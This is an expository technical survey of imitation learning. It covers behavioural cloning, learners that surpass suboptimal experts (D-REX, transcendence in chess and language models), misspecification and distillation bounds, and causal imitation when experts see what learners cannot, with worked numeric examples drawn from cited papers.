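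The judgement that somebody who takes the wrong turn 90% of the time is hardly an expert is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about how the expert's goals lead to its actions, which the log doesn't contain. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much, because a planner that pursues a goal produces the same behaviour as one that works against the opposite goal, and the second explanation is hardly any longer. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot deduce from observation.

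Estimating a reward function before choosing a policy has a related difficulty. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers a log from one deterministic expert, with no data on where other actions lead. With such a log, we can be certain that a reward function makes the expert optimal only if it gives no other action a higher reward than the expert's action in the same state and at the same step.

### The assumption that makes a promise possible

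To guarantee an improvement, a learner needs a set of possible reward functions, 𝓡, small enough that a single policy beats the expert under all of them. The minimax theorem gives the largest improvement it can guarantee. With J*ᵣ for the best return under r,

max over π of min over r in 𝓡 of [Jᵣ(π) − Jᵣ(expert)] = min over r in 𝓡 of [J*ᵣ − Jᵣ(expert)]

This holds if 𝓡 is closed and bounded and contains every average of its members, and if the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's policy and can use any policy. The right-hand side is the smallest shortfall the expert could have. The argument therefore fails if the expert falls short of the optimum by at least some fixed margin under every reward function in 𝓡.

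Knowing that the expert is suboptimal does not guarantee that an engineer can find a better policy. Suppose the engineer knows that one turn earns 1 point and the other nothing, but not which. The expert falls short of optimal by 10 points in one case and 90 in the other, yet no policy is certain to beat it. The set 𝓡 must also contain the average of the two rewards, under which both turns earn half a point and the expert has no shortfall. If the engineer instead knows that A is worth at least half a point more than B, always taking A is certain to beat the expert by at least 5 points.

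Researchers have supplied such information in several forms. Syed and Schapire (discussed again under inferring goals) assume that the designer knows which features of a state raise the reward and which lower it. Brown and colleagues assume that adding noise to a clone makes it worse. At the junctions, this rules out the case where B is rewarded, because noise moves the probability of taking A from 0.9 towards 0.5, which lowers the return from 90 towards 50 if A is rewarded but raises it from 10 towards 50 if B is.

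The D-REX algorithm runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise, fits a reward function that scores the less noisy runs higher, and trains a new policy on that reward by trial and error. It beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 while the demonstrator averaged 3.7.

Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator, for rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step:

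J* − J(expert) > v + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the estimated reward at any state, and v measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the optimal policy's. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2 points. If the demonstrator is within 2 points of the optimum, the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition is easier to meet with a worse demonstrator, provided the reward estimate is equally accurate.

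A third kind of assumption is a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal performance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's shortfall is within its limit. If one turn at the junctions earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, a limit of 20 points excludes the reward function that favours B, since the expert's shortfall under it would be 90. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. The paper shows that the set can come close to the set of reward functions under which the true optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, as long as the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour and the declared limits are true.

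They also compare their method with two standard methods that fit a single reward function to all the demonstrations. For each standard method, there is a constant C such that, however small the bound on their own method's error, some dataset leads the standard method to a reward under which the truly optimal policy scores at least C below the highest-scoring policy. This is a worst-case result, and the dataset can change as the bound shrinks. The set of rewards their own method produces still includes uninformative ones, such as a reward that is the same for every action, so they need a further rule for choosing from the set.

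### Taking the most probable action

A simpler assumption is that the expert's most frequent action in each state is the best one. An engineer can then skip estimating a reward function, train the clone as usual, and have it always take its most probable action. At the junctions, this raises the clone's accuracy from 90% to 100%.

The same step, taking the most probable action, makes systematic errors worse. If the expert takes the wrong action, B, 60% of the time, a faithful clone is right 40% of the time, but a clone that takes the most probable action is never right. When there are more than two actions, the right one can be the most probable without having a majority. For example, an expert choosing among ten actions might be right only 20% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other nine. Each wrong action then has a probability of about 9%, so the most probable action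 is still the right one.

The expert's overall accuracy does not determine which of these happens. In the table, every state has two actions, all states are equally common, and actions don't affect the next state.

| When the expert errs | Accuracy of expert and faithful clone | Accuracy when taking the most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time in every state | 90% | 100% |
| Always, in one state in ten | 90% | 90% |
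| 60% of the time, in one state in six | 90% | 83% |
| 60% of the time in every state | 40% | 0% |

The cart that learned to pause at the start of each episode belongs in the table's second row, because its expert made the same mistake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people are irrational in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and inconsistency over time, so a log of human behaviour probably contains every kind of error in the table. Randomness is not always a mistake, though. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses randomly among the three moves with almost equal probability, and a copy that always plays the most common one is easy to beat.

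In language models, the temperature, τ, is the usual control for moving between faithful copying and always taking the most probable action. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. With two actions to choose from and τ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 for the right action rises to 0.988, while a probability of 0.4 falls to 0.31. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable action approaches 1.

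### Chess models that beat their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model trained by imitation can outperform every expert in its training data, which they call transcendence. Their theory assumes that an expert picked uniformly at random labels each input, and that the model has unlimited data and can represent any policy. The model that minimises log loss is then the average of the experts' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the model never beats the best expert when sampled at temperature τ = 1.

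At low temperatures, a model trained by imitation can outperform the best expert it copies. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so exactly when always taking the most probable action earns more on average than that expert does. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one but has the same limit.) This covers a single expert who is optimal except for random slips, and also a group of specialists. Suppose one driver always turns correctly in the east of a city and picks at random among four turns in the west, while another does the opposite. Each is right 62.5% of the time over the whole city. In their pooled data, the correct turn has a probability of 62.5% everywhere and each wrong turn 12.5%, so taking the most probable turn is always right.

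To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from a Lichess database of about a billion games. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record, without being given the board position or the rules. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5 and rated each model over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

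At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model with a cut-off of 1500 did not outperform its sources.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Small improvements per move can matter a lot when mistakes are hard to undo. If one wrong turn at a junction ended the episode, the expert who is right 90% of the time would average about 9 points out of 100, while a copy that made no mistakes would earn all 100.

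Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves did vary less as the rating cut-off rose. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because there were only three datasets and most middle-game positions were too rare to include. A low temperature may also remove some of the model's own prediction errors, though the theory assumes it makes none. Zhang and colleagues caution that denoising is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

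### Specialists and combined knowledge

The result that a faithful average never beats the best expert assumes that each expert is equally likely to label every input. In practice, lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that faithfully reproduces the pooled text answers 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the questions correctly, without any change in sampling temperature.

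Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and treat it as one of three ways to surpass the sources. They prove a necessary condition for two experts, a and b. With r for an expert's average reward on a question and g for the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it, the average over test questions must satisfy

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

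In words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both sources wrote equally about everything, the left side would be zero and the model would score 60%, the same as its sources.

The effect in the chess models is called skill denoising. It requires the experts to cover the same inputs, including the test inputs, and to make independent errors. In skill generalization, the test inputs never appear in training and no single expert could answer them, so the model has to combine facts from different experts.

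Abreu and colleagues tested all three with a database of about 54,500 facts relating some 25,000 fictional people, places and other things. The names were invented, so the language models could not already know the facts. Each simulated expert had a partly wrong copy of the database and wrote paragraphs from it. The researchers fine-tuned models on these paragraphs, then had them complete statements of the true facts.

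In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a random false answer for each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it gave its most probable answer. This is because about 20 experts agree on each true answer, while the other 80 spread their errors over many false ones. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

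To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave the experts different strengths. An expert who was right about a share s of a cluster mentioned each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α), so a higher α kept experts closer to what they knew. An expert who knew nothing about a cluster never wrote about it at α = 1, but mentioned each of its facts with probability 0.2 at α = 0.8. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The stated motivation is that non-experts often share misconceptions. However, the procedure seems to give each expert its own random errors, so the experiment is weak evidence about shared ones.

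In the generalization test, each expert knew one cluster of facts perfectly, and the questions linked two facts from different clusters, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. The training data included up to 80,000 statements linking two facts from the same cluster. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model biased towards simple solutions will learn to chain facts once storing each linked statement separately would take more space than storing the single facts and a rule for combining them.

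The results were much weaker than for the other two types. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the cross-cluster questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses the most common answer of the right kind. Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised this to 37%. Training the model to write down the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60%. Naming the screenwriter turns the problem into two single-fact questions, each of which some expert could answer, so it becomes a case of skill selection.

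### Which of these are still imitation

Skill selection is imitation in the strict sense, because the model acts on its predictions unchanged. The lawyer and the doctor together behave like a single expert who is right 78% of the time, and a faithful model matches that pooled expert. Its imitation gap is negative compared with either person alone and zero compared with the two combined. The model is still wrong 22% of the time, and more text of the same kind won't change that.

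Denoising trains a model to imitate the expert, but when the model acts, it favours common actions over rare ones instead of matching the expert's distribution. This uses no reward signal, but it assumes that common actions are better. The chess records ended with the result of each game, which an ordinary log of actions lacks, but neither training nor play favoured the winner's moves.

Skill generalization uses the same training objective as cloning, but when no expert can answer a question, there is no behaviour to copy. Many different responses to that question are consistent with the log, and the model's bias towards simple solutions determines which one it gives. Success at skill generalization therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

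D-REX goes beyond imitation because it optimises an estimated reward. The algorithm in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also goes beyond imitation, but it receives the true reward as it acts, which allows it to outperform the expert. It follows a suboptimal expert early on and relies on its own experience where that seems to work better.

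## Learners that cannot represent the expert's behaviour

When no candidate in Π behaves as the expert does, the clone must make some mistakes, and the training method determines which ones. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the imitation gap into three parts. Optimisation error comes from an imperfect search through Π, and finite-sample error comes from too few demonstrations. Misspecification error depends only on the expert and Π, so more computation or data does not reduce it.

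### What cloning converges to

With unlimited demonstrations, cloning with log loss converges to the candidate that best predicts the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. That candidate need not have the highest return.

Suppose a cart makes 100 decisions. At the first, it must turn onto a painted line, and if it misses the turn it earns nothing in the whole episode. At each of the other 99, the expert keeps to the left edge of the line, although the right edge earns the same point. The expert always turns and always keeps left, so its return is 100. The set Π contains only two candidates:

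| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning at the first decision | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Probability of keeping left at each later decision | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Average number of wrong predictions per episode | 9.91 | 1.49 |
| Average log loss per episode | 10.44 | 1.69 |
| Return | 99 | 50 |

B is the better predictor on both measures but earns about half as much. Each new demonstration adds 8.75 more to A's total log loss than to B's, so more data only make cloning more certain to choose B. The 50-point gap is constant in the fixed-problem sense, even though Π contains a candidate that loses only 1 point.

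No other way of scoring the same log can reliably avoid this problem. If only the left edge earned points and missing the turn carried no penalty, B would earn 98 points and A 89, but the log would be the same. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously reduce its reward.

They also point out that the expert's own route may be a poor one for a less capable learner. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get that far. A robot arm might bring a peg close to a hole as a person does, then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch. Practising from the expert's states is of limited use in such cases. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead aim for the best policy the learner can carry out, and show that practising from states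 that policy would visit helps. An engineer can look for such states in recordings of less skilled robots.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner encounters. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) distinguishes three regimes by how much harm this shift can do when data are unlimited.

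In the "easy" regime, Π contains the expert's policy, so the error rate on the expert's states, ε, falls to zero and the clone recovers that policy. The other two regimes are misspecified, so ε has a minimum above zero. They differ in the density ratio, which is how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert does. In the "Goldilocks" regime, this ratio is at most some finite number C in every state. In the "hard" regime, it has no limit because the learner reaches states that the expert never visits.

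The cart that chooses B is in the hard regime, because the expert never misses the turn. Suppose instead that a slippery floor made the cart miss the turn in 5% of the recordings, and the expert then steered it back. The clone would miss the turn in slightly more than half of its episodes, so the density ratio there would be about 10. The recordings would also include examples of how to recover.

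For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues prove that

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ min(H · C · μ · ε, H²ε)

where μ, as before, is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With H = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 20 and μ = 1, the bound is 2 points instead of 10. A finite density ratio therefore limits the damage, but it doesn't make cloning consistent, meaning that the clone's behaviour converges to the expert's. Spencer and colleagues call cloning consistent when the learner observes every relevant variable, the data are unlimited and the demonstrations cover all the states. Realizability is also necessary, since without it ε never reaches zero.

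Spencer and colleagues propose removing the factor C with a simulator, without going back to the expert. The learner runs in the simulator, and the algorithm weights each recorded state by its estimated density ratio. If the learner spends 10% of its time beside a wall and the expert only 1%, recorded states beside the wall count ten times as much in the next fit. The loss is then at most Hμ(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error rate and γ measures the error in the estimated weights. This bound still has a floor because some weighted error remains. The method also has nothing to reweight in the hard regime, where they say repeated access to the expert is unavoidable. They suspect many practical problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but give no measurements to support this.

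### Measuring misspecification over whole episodes

Rohatgi and colleagues ask how close a learner can get to the best candidate in Π when it has only the log. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole episodes:

D²(P, Q) = sum over episodes o of [√P(o) − √Q(o)]²

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no episodes in common. For a deterministic expert, it lies between ρ and 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that the candidate departs from the expert at least once in an episode. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitators that can halt when they are unsure, uses ρ as its measure of misspecification for deterministic policies.

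The approximation factor, C_apx, is the multiplier C in the guarantee introduced at the start. Apart from statistical error, the learner's squared distance from the expert is at most C_apx times the squared distance of the closest candidate. For a deterministic expert, the loss of return is at most 4R times the learner's squared distance, where R is the most reward an episode can pay. Suppose R = 100 and the closest candidate has a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert. With unlimited data, the guaranteed loss is at most 0.4 points if C_apx = 1 and at most 40 points if C_apx = 100. If Π contains the expert's policy, the closest candidate's distance is zero and C_apx doesn't matter.

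### How log loss picks the worse candidate

For cloning with log loss, C_apx grows with the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a set of two candidates. Here is their example with specific numbers.

A model answers each prompt with 100 tokens, and the expert has exactly one answer to each prompt. Of the prompts, 0.1% are of a rare type and 7% are of an awkward type. Candidate A is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives each correct token a probability of 50%. Candidate B is perfect except on the awkward prompts, where its first token is wrong 20% of the time. A therefore answers 0.1% of prompts incorrectly, and B answers 1.4% incorrectly.

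On a rare prompt, A's log loss is 100 × log 2 = 69.3, which averages 0.069 over all episodes. On an awkward prompt, B's log loss is log(1/0.8) = 0.22, which averages 0.016. Cloning therefore selects B, which fails 14 times as often. A's log loss adds up over all hundred tokens, although later errors can't make an answer worse once its first token is wrong. With answers of 1,000 tokens, A's loss would be ten times as large while its failure rate stayed at 0.1%, and cloning would then select even an alternative that failed in 14% of episodes.

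In general, let W be the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate's probability for the same action (W = 2 for A). Rohatgi and colleagues prove that plain cloning achieves a C_apx of order H log W / δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and show that this method cannot avoid the factor H log W even with unlimited data. The engineer can remove the factor 1/δ by training several clones on separate parts of the log and using the remaining demonstrations to choose among them.

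If W is unlimited, C_apx can be infinite. A candidate that gives probability zero to even one action in the log has infinite loss, so cloning rejects it however well it does elsewhere.

### The barrier for token-by-token training

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that replacing log loss with another per-token loss can't remove the dependence on the horizon. Their result concerns "next-token prediction", which they define as any method that minimises a sum of losses, one per token or decision. The theorem covers every learner that chooses its policy for each position in order, using the expert's policy up to that position and its own earlier choices. For any such learner, there is an expert for which C_apx is at least of order H. This is because the learner must commit to each position before taking account of what the expert does later, while the quality of a candidate policy depends on the whole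 episode. More data would not fix this, since the result holds even when the learner knows the expert's probabilities exactly up to the current position. The theorem also covers some interactive methods, including the one that trains a separate policy for each decision in order.

The theorem has two limitations. It applies to sets of candidates without parameter sharing, so it does not directly cover language models. The misspecification in the proof is also tiny, since the closest candidate's squared distance from the expert is 2^(−H). At H = 10, this is about 0.001, and multiplying it by H gives a noticeable 0.01. At H = 100, it is about 10^(−30), which is still negligible after multiplying by H. The theorem therefore establishes a ratio but does not show that the loss is large on long tasks. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a construction with larger misspecification exists. The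 two-candidate example has neither limitation, but it concerns only log loss.

### An estimator that avoids the barrier

The information needed to do better is already in the log. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, achieves a C_apx that doesn't depend on H. It compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded episode, it computes the ratio x of the probabilities that the two candidates give to the whole sequence of actions, then converts it into a score:

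τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

This score lies between −1 and 1. The estimator sums the scores over the log and selects the candidate with the best total against its strongest rival.

In the example with two types of prompt, a rare prompt counts almost 1 against A, and an awkward prompt counts about 0.056 against B. Weighted by how often the prompts occur, these penalties are 0.001 for A and 0.004 for B, so the estimator chooses A. It does so because the score has an upper limit, which prevents one badly predicted episode from outweighing many others.

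However, the method takes a lot of computation. With K candidates, comparing every pair takes time proportional to K²nH. That is feasible for a dozen trained clones, but a million candidates make about 10¹² ordered pairs. For a neural network, the search becomes a min–max problem that scores each set of weights against the alternative that makes its score worst, and the score depends on a product over all H decisions.

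Rohatgi and colleagues also give evidence that no algorithm can do this efficiently in general. They study autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of each token depends on a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. This resembles the last layer of a language model with the rest of the network frozen. Their result assumes that "learning parities with noise" is as hard as cryptographers believe. In that problem, each example is a string of bits, labelled by whether the bits in a hidden subset add up to an odd or an even number. Some labels are wrong, and the task is to recover the subset. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for autoregressive linear models can keep C_apx constant, or even let it grow as slowly as log H. The result does not rule out a factor of √H.

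For models with only two possible tokens, an algorithm can reduce C_apx to order H/K by learning blocks of K tokens at a time. Its running time is polynomial in H for any fixed K, but the time and the number of demonstrations rise steeply with K.

### Distilling a large model into a smaller one

In distillation, a small student model trains to imitate a large teacher model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common method as fine-tuning the student on text the teacher has generated, which is behavioural cloning. If the student is too small to represent the teacher's distribution, the problem is misspecified, and generating more text won't close the gap between the two models.

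The results on C_apx imply that the student may also perform worse than its size requires. Training with log loss can select a student whose complete answers go wrong many times as often as those of the best student of the same size. This factor can grow with answer length, so the risk is greater for long chains of reasoning than for short replies. This is a worst case, and Rohatgi and colleagues don't measure how often it happens in real distillation.

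Distillation has an advantage over imitating a person, because an engineer can often see the probability the teacher gave to each token. Rohatgi and colleagues describe two ways to use these probabilities. One mixes a very small share of the teacher's probability into the student's at every token before taking the logarithm. This prevents infinite losses, so C_apx stays finite whatever the ratio W, although C_apx still grows with H.

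The other way mixes the two probabilities for the whole answer and makes C_apx independent of H. In the example, an equal mixture reduces A's loss on a rare prompt from 69.3 to 0.69, because the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 1. A's average loss is then 0.0007 and B's is 0.007, so training selects A. This method requires a single optimisation instead of a min–max problem, but Rohatgi and colleagues know of no efficient way to do it, even for linear models. Their hardness theorem doesn't cover learners that have access to the teacher's probabilities.

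Engineers can also have the student write and the teacher score what it writes, which is known as on-policy distillation. It is an open question whether interactive methods outside the theorem's scope can overcome the barrier, but they don't remove the mismatch between student and teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on teachers with 1.7 and 4 billion, and found that the strongest teacher was not always the most useful. When the teacher's distribution was too far from the student's, its scores did not reliably separate the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones. The most useful teacher was more advanced than the student but used reasoning the student could learn to follow.

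### Whether larger networks solve the problem

On many standard benchmarks, a large enough network can represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 episodes from each of several simulated control tasks, with other neural networks as the experts. The clone matched the expert's score of 500 in CartPole, and scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 in Walker2d and 4,605 against 4,487 in HalfCheetah. The largest shortfall was in Ant, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, but both scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues used different networks and optimised them more thoroughly, and obtained reasonable results where other researchers had reported that cloning did badly. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that robotics engineers encounter.

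A larger model helps when the learner lacks capacity, but it doesn't supply observations that only the expert has (see the next section). *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested clones without these observations at horizons from 50 to 450 and found that their loss depended strongly on the horizon. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert's policy. This suggests that errors compound more because of misspecification than because of a shortage of data, though the comparison is between two separate sets of experiments.

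A larger network cannot overcome physical differences between the learner and the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that a humanoid robot can't reproduce human movements exactly because its joints and proportions differ. Even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults, so one may be unable to reproduce a policy demonstrated on the other. In distillation, the goal is a small model, so enlarging it would defeat the purpose. When an engineer can enlarge Π, doing so also raises log|Π|, which increases the number of demonstrations that the guarantees require.

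Human text is a harder case to judge. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) doubt that any manageable set of policies includes one that matches how people write, since human behaviour changes over time, can be irrational and depends on things the text doesn't record. Yet language models trained on human text work well, which seems at odds with the pessimistic theory.

Part of the explanation may be that a distance over whole sequences is too strict. Suppose that at every position of a 10,000-token text, the squared Hellinger distance between a model's distribution for the next token and the human one is only 0.001, where the maximum is 2. The squared distance between the two distributions over whole texts is then about 1.99, so the guarantee rules out no behaviour, even with C_apx = 1. Such a model could still be useful, because most differences in wording don't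 affect whether a text serves its purpose. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether their notion of misspecification is meaningful for training language models.

Moulin and colleagues avoid the problem by making assumptions about value functions instead of the expert. Their algorithm, SPOIL, is given a set of functions that must contain the true value function Q of every policy. In each round, a "critic" picks the function from this set that rates the expert's recorded actions furthest above the learner's. The learner then shifts probability towards the actions the critic rates highly. As demonstrations accumulate, the learner's return approaches that of any expert, even one that no simple policy could describe. If the value functions are weighted sums of d known features, the number of demonstrated decisions needed to get within ε of the expert's return grows in proportion to d/ε².

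For the cart, this assumption could supply the information missing from the log. If every function in the set gave the left and right edges the same value, the critic could penalise the learner for missing turns but not for choosing a different edge from the expert. But the engineer would need to know in advance that the edges are equivalent. The learner must also be able to observe the features and carry out the actions, so the method doesn't help a robot that lacks the expert's senses or body.

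## Experts who know what the learner cannot see

Suppose a prize worth 1 point lies behind one of K closed doors, with equal probability for each. The expert can see which door hides the prize and opens it. The learner can't see this, but it can look behind the doors before it opens one, which lowers its score by c points. The episode ends when a door opens.

Every episode looks the same to the learner at the start, so its best prediction of the expert's action gives each door a probability of 1/K. A clone that acts on this prediction gets an average return of 1/K, while a learner that looks first gets 1 − c. With K = 4 and c = 0.1, the returns are 0.25 and 0.9, and more demonstrations do not reduce the difference of 0.65.

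The expert earns 1, so the clone's imitation gap is 0.75. Of this gap, 0.1 is the reward any learner must give up to get information the expert already has, without which it cannot reliably find the prize. The other 0.65 is lost by imitating the expert.

Copying the expert can even be worse than always opening the most likely door. If the prize is behind the first door 40% of the time and behind each of the other three 20% of the time, the clone opens the doors in those proportions. It then finds the prize in 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of episodes, while a learner that always opened the first door would find it in 40%.

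### Why more labels do not help

The expert never needs to look, so it never demonstrates looking. Log loss also penalises any candidate that gives looking any probability. A candidate that looks half the time has only half its probability left for the doors, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its loss on every demonstration.

DAgger has the same problem. The expert's label for the starting state is always a door, so the clone doesn't learn that it should look first. If the clone happened to look anyway, the next label would also be a door, and the clone could learn to open the one where it saw the prize.

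The expert could instead report the value of each action, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Averaged over the possible prize locations, opening a given door is worth 0.25 and looking is worth 0.9, so a learner that followed these averages would look. But the same calculation favours any delay. If waiting reduces the reward by 0.05 and reveals nothing, its value is 0.95, because the calculation assumes that someone who knows where the prize is will act next. The learner would then wait at every step and never open a door.

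*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the behaviour missing from the demonstrations uses only actions the expert takes. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there, while the learner sees only a short distance. If the labels cover the corridor evenly, half of them are left and half are right wherever the learner can't see an end, so the clone moves at random. With 20 steps to each end and a view of one step, it takes 19² = 361 moves on average before either end comes into view. A learner that kept walking in one direction would need 19, and could turn round if the goal wasn't there. The expert never demonstrates this search because it never walks towards the wrong end.

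Weihs and colleagues prove a general rule behind both examples. If the learner can represent every policy that depends only on its own observations, imitation with log loss converges to the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations that look the same to the learner. They also measured the effect in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, varying how far the learner could see and the range of vision for which the teacher was optimal. Learners came close to the best performance possible for their range when the teacher had the same range, and did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further.

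### When copying can match the expert

The imitation gap can be zero if, given what the learner observes, the expert's extra information does not change its action. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, write this as a conditional independence, which amounts to

P(expert's action | learner's view, expert's view) = P(expert's action | learner's view)

In the door example, the left side is 1 for the door with the prize and 0 for the others, while the right side is 1/4 for each door, so the condition fails. When the condition holds, the learner could follow the expert's policy, and the earlier guarantees for realizable problems apply.

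The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When two routes are equally good, a learner that can't reproduce the expert's choice between them still gets the same return.

A more precise test therefore has to consider how the hidden information affects the reward. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give one based on a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The graph has four variables:

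- Z, the speeds and positions of the cars, which the drone records
- L, the tail light of the car in front, which the driver sees and the drone does not
- X, the driver's acceleration, which depends on Z and L
- Y, the reward, which depends on X, Z and L and which nobody records

The test starts by deleting the arrow from X to Y, so that the action no longer affects the reward. It passes if learning X would then reveal nothing more about Y to someone who already knows Z. Here it fails because of the path X ← L → Y. Hard braking suggests that the light is on, and the light affects the reward. If the light influenced the driver but not the reward, this path would disappear, and a clone that copied the driver's behaviour given Z would match the driver's return.

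Zhang and colleagues prove that this test, the π-backdoor criterion, is necessary and sufficient when the learner knows only the graph and the log. If some set of observed variables passes, a learner that copies the expert's action probabilities conditional on those variables matches the expert in every task with that graph. If no set passes, every learner fails to match the expert on at least one such task.

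In their example of failure, each variable has two values, and the light L is equally likely to be on or off whatever Z is. The right action is 1 if Z and L are equal and 0 otherwise. The driver always acts correctly and earns 1. The clone sees only Z, so it takes each action half the time and earns 0.5. Unlike in the doors example, no other policy based on Z would do better. The criterion determines whether a learner can match the expert, not whether another method could do better than a clone.

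A learner can sometimes match an expert even when it lacks one of the expert's senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner with no microphone. In this example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on every side can work out what the driver heard and earn the full reward of 1. If the learner has no side cameras, no policy earns more than 0.5.

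Giving the clone more inputs can also make it worse. In another motorway experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the next lane, which depends on both the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward but not the driver's actions. A clone that used the neighbouring car's braking to infer the tail light therefore made its own actions depend on the weather. The distance between its distribution of rewards and the driver's was 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a clone that ignored the neighbouring car.

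Even when the graph fails the test, a learner can sometimes use the data in the log to match the expert. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the log also records the outcome and an intermediate effect of the action, so a learner can calculate what each action causes. The expert succeeds 82% of the time. Given the example's probabilities, a learner could match that rate by always taking the same action, while a clone that took each action as often as the expert did would succeed about 70% of the time.

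### Several decisions in a row

When a task involves more than one decision, a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a driver hears a traffic report, chooses a lane, and later chooses an exit that suits the lane. The learner can't hear the report and has to guess the lane. If it can see the queue that the report described before it reaches the exit, it can learn how the driver's choice of exit relates to the queue and ignore the lane it guessed. If only the exit affects the reward, guessing the wrong lane does not reduce the reward.

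Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to such cases. Their version works backwards from the last decision. At each step, with all later decisions assumed to be under the learner's control, either the single-decision criterion must hold or the current action must no longer affect the reward. They prove that this version is also necessary and sufficient, and give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs for each decision in polynomial time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with the standard criterion for estimating the effect of a series of actions, and gives examples in which each holds and the other fails.

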